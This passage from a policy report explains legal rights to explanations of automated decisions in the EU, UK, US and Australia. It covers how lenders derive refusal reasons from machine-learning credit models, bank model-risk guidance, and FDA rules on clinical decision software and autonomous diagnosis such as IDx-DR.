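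The lender must give this explanation even if the score came from a bureau, so it will need enough information from the bureau to explain the score. Banks in the SCHUFA case generally didn't have that information. The directive covers only consumer credit, and CK's contract would probably fall outside it, because paying a monthly fee for an ongoing phone service does not normally count as borrowing.

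### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can put a system in this class, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. *Article 86*, reproduced on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of nearly any kind of system in the annex. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision.

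This right still applies when a person makes the decision based on a system's output. The requirement to explain the main elements of the decision is broader than anything in the GDPR. If a manager rejects a candidate partly because of a software ranking and partly because of the interview, the explanation should presumably cover both. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

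However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, the GDPR has covered most fully automated decisions, and the credit directive now covers many loans. Article 86 therefore applies mainly to decisions that involve both people and automated systems, in fields such as hiring, education and welfare.

Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems in Annex III, the first three sections of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendments did not postpone. An independent online edition of the Act gives the August date in *Article 86*, and the Future of Privacy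 Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date for the Act's general application.

The right therefore already exists on paper, but the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. On one possible reading, no system will legally be high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 would have nothing to apply to until then. On another, Article 86 already applies because it identifies its systems by referring to Annex III, which is not in the postponed sections.

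The second reading is more generous to applicants, but another provision removes most of its value. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act counts deployers as operators. The postponed date is in December 2027, so no system in use today can yet have met that condition. Taken literally, the provision means that deployers owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until then, whichever reading of "high-risk" is correct. This interpretation is somewhat open to dispute because other parts of Chapter III started to apply earlier, but the preamble to the amendments supports it.

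The exemption also continues after the delay ends. Suppose a vendor first sells a program for ranking job applications in March 2027 and never redesigns it. An employer that buys a copy in 2029 is still exempt, because according to the preamble the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A candidate whom this employer rejects would not have the right under Article 86 that a candidate rejected with the help of a newer program would have. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline. Critics raised this problem before the amendments passed, as Tech Policy Press reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. How much the exemption matters will depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design.

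### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The Commission presented the AI amendments in November 2025 together with a separate bill that would change the GDPR. The bill would rewrite Article 22, replacing the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also settle what "necessary for a contract" means, so that a bank could treat an automated decision as necessary even if its employees could make the same decision. At present, a customer can argue that automation is unnecessary because employees are available to decide. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain.

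The law adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act and two product-safety regulations, but not the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR and the judgments that interpret it therefore stay in force unless the separate bill passes.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain has already loosened its version of the EU rule. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, deployers no longer need a contract, consent or a special law to make a significant decision automatically. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Deployers must tell people about significant automated decisions, hear their objections, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. These duties apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet* judgments but need not follow them,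 because both came after Britain left the EU.

From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with the California privacy agency's rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. The rules do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. Otherwise, the business must notify people before using the system and explain on request how it processed their information and what the outcome was. In many cases it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. The business need not reveal trade secrets, and California has no equivalent of the European procedure in which a court first examines the secret. The state's privacy law also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many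 bank loans fall outside these rules. However, federal law requires lenders to give applicants the reasons for a refusal.

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on the same day, replacing a 2024 statute that the legislature had postponed. Its scope is broader because it applies when a system materially influences an important decision, even if an employee makes the final choice. After an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the system's role in plain language and give the person a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

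Australia's disclosure duty, which applies from 10 December 2026, is broad in scope but requires little. It covers computer programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, and programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. Organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions the programs make or contribute to, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The policy will contain nothing about an individual applicant's refusal. In 2023 the Australian government agreed that people should be able to ask how such decisions are made, but the amendment that created the disclosure duty did not include that right.

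### Decisions in which a person takes part

| Law | What triggers it | What the deployer owes | Applies from | Applies if a person genuinely takes part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | An explanation to the person on request, usually with human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 | No, unless an outside score largely settles the matter |
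| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit check that involves automated processing | Notice to refused applicants, and an explanation and review on request | 20 November 2026 | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, to the person on request | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in effect | Yes |
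| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information to the person, human intervention and a chance to contest | February 2026 | No |
| California's regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Notice to the person beforehand, and the logic and outcome on request | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A system that materially influences an important decision | An account of the system's role to the person after an adverse decision | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
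| Australia's privacy amendment | A program that makes a significant decision or contributes to it directly | A general description to the public in a privacy policy | 10 December 2026 | Yes |

Suppose an employer's own software ranks job applicants, and a manager reads each file, considers the ranking and rejects one applicant. In Britain and California, these laws do not entitle the applicant to an explanation of the ranking. The GDPR doesn't either, because the manager made a real decision that no outside bureau had already determined. In Colorado, the employer would have to tell her what part the software played.

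If the same employer let the software reject applicants without the manager, every law in the table except the credit directive could apply. Employers can therefore avoid the stricter duties by keeping a person in the process. This is sensible if the manager really assesses each applicant, since the applicant then gets the human judgement that these laws would otherwise let her request. But she still doesn't learn how the software ranked her, and the ranking may have determined which files the manager read most carefully.

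## How do the requirements affect machine learning in lending and banking?

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused a loan, whether a computer, a person or both made the decision. Bank supervisors also expect banks to show that their credit-scoring models are sound. Machine learning makes both tasks harder, but for different reasons.

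### From a score to four reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for its decision. The reasons must be specific and describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the American research organisation FinRegLab developed with a group of banks, explains how lenders derive these reasons from a score.

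Before launching a model, the lender chooses an explanation method and a comparison group of applicants. It also draws up a list of plain-language reasons and assigns each of the model's inputs to one of them. When the model refuses someone, software works out how much each input contributed to the gap between her score and the comparison group's, often by Shapley attribution. The lender adds up the contributions under each reason and sends her the largest four or five. FinRegLab gives this example of a refused applicant:

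| Input | Contribution | Reason assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Too many recent late card payments |
| Late payments on store cards, last 30 days | 0.20 | Too many recent late card payments |
| Late payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Too many recent late card payments |
| Late payments on store cards, last 90 days | 0.15 | Too many recent late card payments |
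| Share of credit limits in use today | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Average share in use, last 6 months | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Total unsecured debt | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies in the last 5 years | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcies |

If the lender sent the top four inputs, the applicant would read about late card payments four times. When the lender groups related inputs, late payments count for 0.70, credit use for 0.20, and unsecured balances and bankruptcies for 0.10 each, so she learns about all four problems.

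However, the lender chooses the groups. If it treated bank cards and store cards as separate reasons, each would count for 0.35 and credit use would come third. Unsecured balances and bankruptcies would then tie for the last place on a four-reason notice, and one of them would be left out, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. FinRegLab warns that careless grouping can hide how a model works, but lenders disagree about how much detail the law requires.

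The lender also has some freedom in choosing the comparison group. Federal guidance accepts the average of applicants who only just passed, the average of all applicants, or another method that gives similar results. Some lenders instead measure how far each factor fell short of the best possible score. A different comparison group can produce a different main reason, as happened with Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicant.

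Lenders can test whether a reason in a notice is accurate by changing the part of the applicant's record that it cites. In FinRegLab's example, the lender replaces the applicant's number of late payments with that of a randomly chosen good applicant, who has none, and scores the record again. If her predicted risk falls and the notice no longer lists late payments as a reason, that is evidence that the reason was accurate.

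Some relationships are hard to state in a short phrase. Models often learn that people who hardly use their credit cards, and people who have nearly reached their limits, are riskier than moderate users. "Credit use too high" would then be false for an applicant who was refused partly because she used too little. A lender can write a separate reason for each case and send it to the right applicants. Or it can force the model to treat higher use as always riskier, which simplifies the notice but may make the predictions worse. In that case, the duty to explain changes lending decisions as well as the notices.

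### What the notice can leave out

The lender doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor mattered, or whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. It also doesn't have to describe its decision rules or what would have led to approval. Regulation B's sample reasons include "length of residence", from which the applicant can learn almost nothing about what went wrong. But the lender can't just say that her score was too low or that she failed its internal standards. If it automatically refuses everyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason.

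This is less than the EU's highest court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but American applicants receive it without having to ask or sue. The notice is most useful for finding factual errors. An applicant who has never had a mortgage, but reads that she was refused for late mortgage payments, knows that something is wrong with her file. The notice is much less useful for recourse, as Carla's example showed.

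A more detailed explanation isn't always more helpful. FinRegLab notes that a notice citing late mortgage payments might lead a borrower to pay the mortgage first and neglect other debts, even though missing those payments would hurt her score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer broader wording, such as "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". Few of them test the wording on customers, so there is little evidence about which version helps people more.

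### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued a circular on complex models in 2022. The CFPB said that a lender may not use an algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It also told lenders to check the accuracy of any approximate method they use to produce the reasons.

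Under a second circular, issued in 2023, a lender may not choose the closest item from Regulation B's list of sample reasons if the real reason is something else. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of what she buys, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should tell her which purchases counted against her.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* mentions the one on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one on sample reasons. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB said nobody should enforce the documents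 while it reviewed them, and that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

The withdrawal probably matters less than it appears to, because the Act and Regulation B still apply and contain no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't work out the real reasons for its decision still can't send an accurate notice. Lenders have lost a clear statement of how the CFPB would read the rule and an explicit instruction to check their explanation methods. That instruction was sensible, because some of the methods work badly.

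### Testing the explanation tools

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools on credit models for FinRegLab. They built models to predict serious card delinquency or bankruptcy within two years, using credit bureau records of just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs, while two complex ones, a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network, used 652.

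The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent as refused. For 3,000 refused applicants, they had each tool identify the four inputs that best explained the refusal. Five technology companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four more sets of answers from free software.

Nobody knows the four true reasons why a model with 652 inputs refused an applicant, so Blattner and Spiess used indirect tests. In one, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs caused the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. In the other, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the predicted risk fell below 10 percent.

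| How the tool chose the four inputs | Neighbours approved, complex models | Approved after improvement, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after improvement, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

Lower figures are better in the columns about neighbours, and higher figures are better in the columns about improvement. On the complex models, the SHAP tools in the table did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better. Improving the four inputs that LIME picked raised the predicted risk by about one percentage point on average. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, as expected, because it fits straight lines. A lender that had used LIME for years without trouble could therefore start sending poor reasons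 when it replaced a logistic regression with a complex model.

Two good tools can also disagree. On the complex models, any two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four inputs, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Some of this disagreement is trivial, as when one tool picks payments more than 30 days late and another picks payments more than 90 days late. But when the researchers grouped the inputs by kind of information, the overlap on the complex models rose only to about 2.3. Two lenders using the same model could therefore send the same applicant notices that share little more than half of their reasons.

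Even with the best tools, most refused applicants would still have been refused after all four inputs improved. Blattner and Spiess attribute this partly to the large number of inputs, as each of the 652 has little effect alone, and partly to many applicants being far from the cut-off. The SHAP tools did no better on this measure with the simple regression, so readable models don't solve the problem of recourse.

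These results support using some tools and not others, but they don't show that any lender's notices are accurate. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test how lenders turn inputs into written reasons. As the grouping example shows, a lender can lose important information at that stage.

### How much more accurate were the complex models?

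The same study used the AUC to measure how well each model ranked applicants. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The logistic regression scored 0.820 and the boosted trees 0.871, so the trees put about 28 percent fewer of these pairs in the wrong order (12.9 percent against 18.0 percent).

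That is a large improvement for a lender, but it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by requiring an explainable model. The trees had 652 inputs and the regression had 44, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. The small neural network, which used the same 44 inputs as the regression, scored only 0.802.

The technology companies also built six models from the same data. One used only 20 inputs and a method its maker had designed to be easy to interpret. The study doesn't match scores to companies, but the lowest of the six scores was 0.844, so the interpretable model closed at least 47 percent of the gap between the regression and the boosted trees. Blattner and Spiess think their regression was probably more complex than the models lenders were already using, so the gain over ordinary practice could be larger than 0.051.

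A later study, FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, used accounts opened in 2018 and 2019 and added information from applicants' bank accounts to credit bureau data. Machine learning with both kinds of data predicted best. Machine learning with credit bureau data alone generally came second, which suggests that machine learning itself helps, and not just the extra data.

### Showing that a model makes sense

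A bank's supervisor wants to know whether a model could lead the bank into bad loans. From 2011 to April 2026, the main American guidance on this was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies told banks to have their models validated by experts who had not built them and had enough authority to get them changed.

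Validators check a model's results and assess its conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design. They ask whether the data suit the purpose, whether the method is appropriate, and whether the relationships in the model make economic sense. The 2011 guidance called for the developers' judgements to be "consistent with published research and with sound industry practice".

Asking why a model works can reveal problems that tests of its predictions miss. A bank has to wait two years to find out whether a prediction about the next two years was right. It can test the model on old loans in the meantime, but a pattern in old loans may not last. Suppose a bank first offers its phone app to long-standing customers, and a model learns that people who apply by app rarely default. The model would pass every test on past loans, then fail when the bank opened the app to everyone. A validator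 who asked why using an app should make someone a better borrower could catch the mistake before the bank lost money.

In a logistic regression with 20 inputs, the validator can ask that question about each weight. A boosted model has no single weight for the app. Charts of an input's average effect help, but they can hide cases where the input raises the prediction in some combinations and lowers it in others. The validator may have good evidence that the model works but be unable to explain clearly why.

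These requirements slow banks down. Some banks require developers to build a traditional model as well and show that the complex one is enough of an improvement to justify the extra work. According to FinRegLab, developers may face major rework and a long delay if a validator objects to the choice of data after the model is finished. Many banks now involve validators earlier for this reason.

FinRegLab also argues that traditional models get less scrutiny than they should. A developer with four similar measures of card limits may keep two without knowing what risk each one captures, or when a discarded measure would have predicted better. Banks usually document what they included much more carefully than what they left out. The criticism is fair and resembles the finding that people overestimate how well they understand a human judge. But a validator can at least see what the two chosen measures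 do, and those are the measures that affect borrowers.

### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 letter. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also issued the guidance.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks generally, in proportion to their size and complexity | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
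| Evidence of conceptual soundness | A documented design that fits research and industry practice | A documented design, with interpretability measures or benchmarking where these are more practical than theory |
| Machine learning | Not mentioned | Covered, except for generative and agentic AI |
| Legal force | Guidance, though banks widely treated it as a requirement | Guidance that expressly disclaims enforceable standards |

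The change to conceptual soundness is the most important one for credit models. A bank that can't give a theory for a boosted model can now point to Shapley results or compare the model with others. This is realistic, but neither fully replaces a theory. Blattner and Spiess's tests show that the result depends heavily on which tool a bank picks. Comparing models would miss the problem with the phone app if both models had learned it from the same past loans.

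The statement that the guidance isn't enforceable changes less, because federal rules have barred examiners since 2021 from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 26-2 refers to those rules. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. But a validator who wants to block a model now has a weaker text to cite.

The guidance excludes generative models, such as chatbots, and agentic models, which carry out tasks by themselves, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Banks may still use them, but have to rely on their general risk management to decide which controls to apply. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and the other two agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including these systems. It also withdrew its handbook on model risk, in which it had told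 banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its intended use.

None of this affects the notice to a refused applicant. A bank might satisfy its supervisor with a benchmark and still break Regulation B because it cannot give the applicant accurate reasons. In American consumer lending, the duty to explain a decision to the applicant is now firmer than the expectation that a bank explain its model to its supervisor.

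### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Supervisors elsewhere face the same problem. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) argue that weak explainability hinders the adoption of AI in finance. Banks are wary of models they don't understand, and supervisors are unlikely to trust the results. The paper also notes that existing rules call for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and that a model nobody can explain counts as riskier. The rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

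The evidence that these requirements are an obstacle to machine learning in finance comes mainly from reports by firms and supervisors. In an industry survey that the paper cites, explainability was the AI issue that financial firms raised most often with their regulators. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show how many models banks would have adopted under different rules.

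Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes accept a model that falls short of their standard for explanation. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models, and the shortfall would have to be limited. The bank would also have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, closer human oversight, and automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. For the most important uses, the bank would have to be ready to switch the model off quickly.

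The proposal seems better suited to fraud detection than to lending. A fraud model that starts blocking honest customers will produce complaints within hours, so a circuit breaker can limit the damage. A credit model that starts approving the wrong people may look fine for a year, and by then the bank has made the loans, so most of the protection would have to come from testing before launch. A supervisor who granted such a waiver also could not excuse an American lender from sending accurate reasons, because a statute requires them.

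### Where machine learning is common and where it is rare

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), suggests that explanation requirements haven't kept AI out of finance in general. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, 75 percent of the 118 firms surveyed were already using AI, and nearly half of these had only a "partial understanding" of it. The share of firms using AI had risen from 58 percent in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Over the same period, the share of AI uses that came from outside suppliers rose from 17 percent to a third. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues link the partial understanding to these suppliers, who may not reveal how their models work.

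The three-quarters figure covers every use of AI, from drafting documents to approving loans, so it doesn't show how many firms let AI make decisions about customers. Firms saw the greatest benefits in data analysis, detecting money laundering and fraud, and cybersecurity. The regulators run the survey every two years. These results were published in November 2024 and are already old for such a fast-changing field.

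The pattern is similar in the United States, where financial firms began using machine learning to detect fraud decades ago but banks have been slower to use it for approving loans. FinRegLab attributes this to both regulatory and technical causes, and reports that a number of banks have begun to adapt their practices. These banks tend to limit the number of inputs, and they retrain a fixed model from time to time instead of letting it learn continuously. They rarely use generative AI to approve loans because they don't think they can control the risks.

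Lenders that aren't banks must give applicants the same notices as banks, but regulators supervise their models less closely. FinRegLab suggests that these lenders may be more likely than banks to use models with thousands of inputs. Model validation may therefore restrain banks more than the notices do, but the evidence is weak because the two kinds of lender also differ in their customers, technology and willingness to take risks.

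Machine learning is rarest in the models that set regulatory capital, the minimum amount of its own funds that a bank must hold against losses. Large banks may calculate part of this with internal models. A model that finds less risk lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors have good reason to be suspicious of one they can't follow. In 2001 the international committee that sets these standards wrote that a black box that bank staff don't understand gives no confidence in its estimates. One exception is the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

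Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow more such models, but only for certain kinds of risk or with a stricter output floor. The floor limits how far a bank's internal model can reduce its required capital below what the standard method requires. Current international rules set it at 72.5 percent of that requirement once fully in force. If the standard method requires £100 million and the bank's own model calculates £60 million, the bank must hold £72.5 million. A floor of 85 percent for a model that nobody can fully explain would raise that to £85 million. The bank could still use the model to manage its risks, but it would gain less from any error that understated them.

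## How do the requirements affect machine learning in medicine?

In the United States, developers of medical software can sometimes avoid regulatory review by showing doctors the basis for the software's recommendations. Lenders, by contrast, must give reasons to the applicants they refuse, however accurate their models are.

The option comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence about a device before anyone sells it. The Act exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

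| Condition | Software that can meet it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or lab instruments | Uses a radiologist's written report | Measures a lump on the scan itself |
| It works from accepted medical information | Uses a blood pressure reading or a clinical guideline | Uses data that nobody can trace to an accepted source |
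| It supports a health professional's judgement without directing it | Lists treatment options for a doctor | Gives its advice to the patient |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendation | Shows how the patient matches a named guideline | Doesn't disclose which facts it used |

Software that analyses scans or heart traces is a device however clearly it explains its results, so much medical machine learning can't qualify for the exemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The exemption therefore matters mainly for software that works from a patient's written record.

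### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how it works in general, what data they built it on, and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the software show the relevant information for each patient and flag anything missing. These recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software too.

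The doctor needs time to read all this, so software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption from device regulation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt, but the same program is regulated as a device if it predicts the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance doesn't set a cutoff between the two.

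The FDA gives examples of two nearly identical programs, only one of which counts as a medical device. The first ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It is exempt because the doctor receives the full study reports and can see which studies best match the patient. The second ranks treatments for depression in the same way, but it is a device because its developer doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies match best. The FDA doesn't suggest in these examples that the exempt program gives better advice.

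Evidence of accuracy doesn't make up for missing disclosure either. The developer of a third program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and reports how well it detects cancer. The FDA still treats the program as a device, partly because doctors can't tell which variables influenced a recommendation.

The FDA loosened its position in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger also read the new guidance as accepting less detailed disclosure, and ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

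A developer that can't or won't disclose this much generally has to satisfy the FDA that its product is safe and effective. This may be easier than it sounds, since most authorised AI devices reached the market because their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a new clinical trial. The developer of an exempt program describes its own tests to doctors, and nobody at the FDA checks them before the sale, so doctors are left to catch errors that a regulator might have found.

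### Do explanations help with one patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods can support this kind of reliance. Their paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, discusses heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output.

Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and a heat map of the areas that affected the result highlights the lower right lung. A doctor who sees a cloudy patch there will probably assume that the model responded to the patch. But the same area contains ribs, blood vessels and the edge of the diaphragm, and the map doesn't show which feature affected the result. The doctor has to infer the reason, and tends to choose one that makes the model look sensible.

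Post-hoc explanations also contain errors. If the map highlights the patient's shoulder, either the model or the map could be wrong, and even if it highlights the lung, the diagnosis may still be wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that these methods can't tell a doctor whether to trust the output for an individual patient, and may make the doctor too confident. They would instead rely on thorough testing in varied groups of patients. Their position is close to that of the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy ahead of explanation in medicine.

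The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of opaque ones. Her reason was that an interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe the model. But a doctor can still misread an accurate explanation, and interpretable models are harder to build for images than for a table of test results.

Explanation methods have also exposed faulty models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but did much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps helped show that the models were relying partly on features such as the text markers that technicians place at the edge of an image. Ghassemi and colleagues support using explanation methods in this way, to audit a model over many cases, but they object to using them to justify a single diagnosis.

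A stronger reply is that testing shows how often a model is right, but a doctor has to decide whether this patient is an exception. If she can see that the software never received last week's kidney test, she has a good reason to discount its advice. Knowing which inputs the software received doesn't require a heat map or any other reconstruction of the model's reasoning. Much of what the FDA asks developers to disclose is information of this kind, and Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to it. The criticism applies much more to the agency's wish that doctors also learn which variables drove a recommendation, at least when a post-hoc method has to identify them.

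### A diagnosis without a doctor

The FDA has accepted test results in place of a doctor's review. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. An employee at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and no doctor has to look at the pictures. If the pictures are clear enough, the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

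Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the diagnostic program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Employees with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company that made it until the trial ended. Specialist photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same people's eyes, and three expert readers graded those without seeing the program's answers.

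The company discussed the targets with the FDA in advance. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

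Both results exceeded their targets, but the evidence is stronger for specificity. The interval for sensitivity extends below the 85 percent target, so the program's true sensitivity may be below the target. The trial did rule out a sensitivity of 75 percent, which was the formal test of success.

Among the 819 people with fully analysable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program missed 25 of them. It cleared 581 people to come back in a year, about 4 percent of whom should have seen a specialist. It did better on the most serious cases, catching 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. Another 40 people had no expert grading. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

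The company paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. The locked software and independent data management are reasonable but incomplete protection against bias.

The trial did not test ophthalmologists alongside the program. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly detected between 33 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. The program looks much better than that, but the patients were different. An ophthalmologist may also notice other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had a feature that can indicate glaucoma, and the program, which wasn't designed to look for it, flagged only five. The FDA therefore required the company to show that its program reached a fixed level of reliability on one narrow task, not that it was better than a person.

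The program's design is partly understandable because separate detectors look for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages, and another model combines their results. This design may help engineers find a fault, but the FDA authorised the program based on its measured performance.

According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, the decision created a new category of moderate-risk device, so makers of later products could compare them with this one. A rival program from AEYE Health that works with a handheld camera has since won clearance. The company reports a sensitivity of 92 to 93 percent for the program, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*.

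If IDx-DR wrongly clears a patient, the clinic's doctor can hardly defend a reading made by the program. Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the program's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems must do the same. Neither the promise nor the policy is a law, and a clinic is still responsible for its own mistakes, such as failing to pass on a referral. But the patient has an identifiable party to hold responsible, even though nobody explained the result to her.

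### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah waived some of its laws to let a chatbot from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The chatbot questions the patient, checks a national pharmacy database, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The latest public evidence is Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, which reported in July that doctors were still reviewing all of the chatbot's prescription renewals and that the company expected to automate them fully soon. Under the plan that Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The chatbot can then act alone, and reviewers look at a random sample of about 10 percent.

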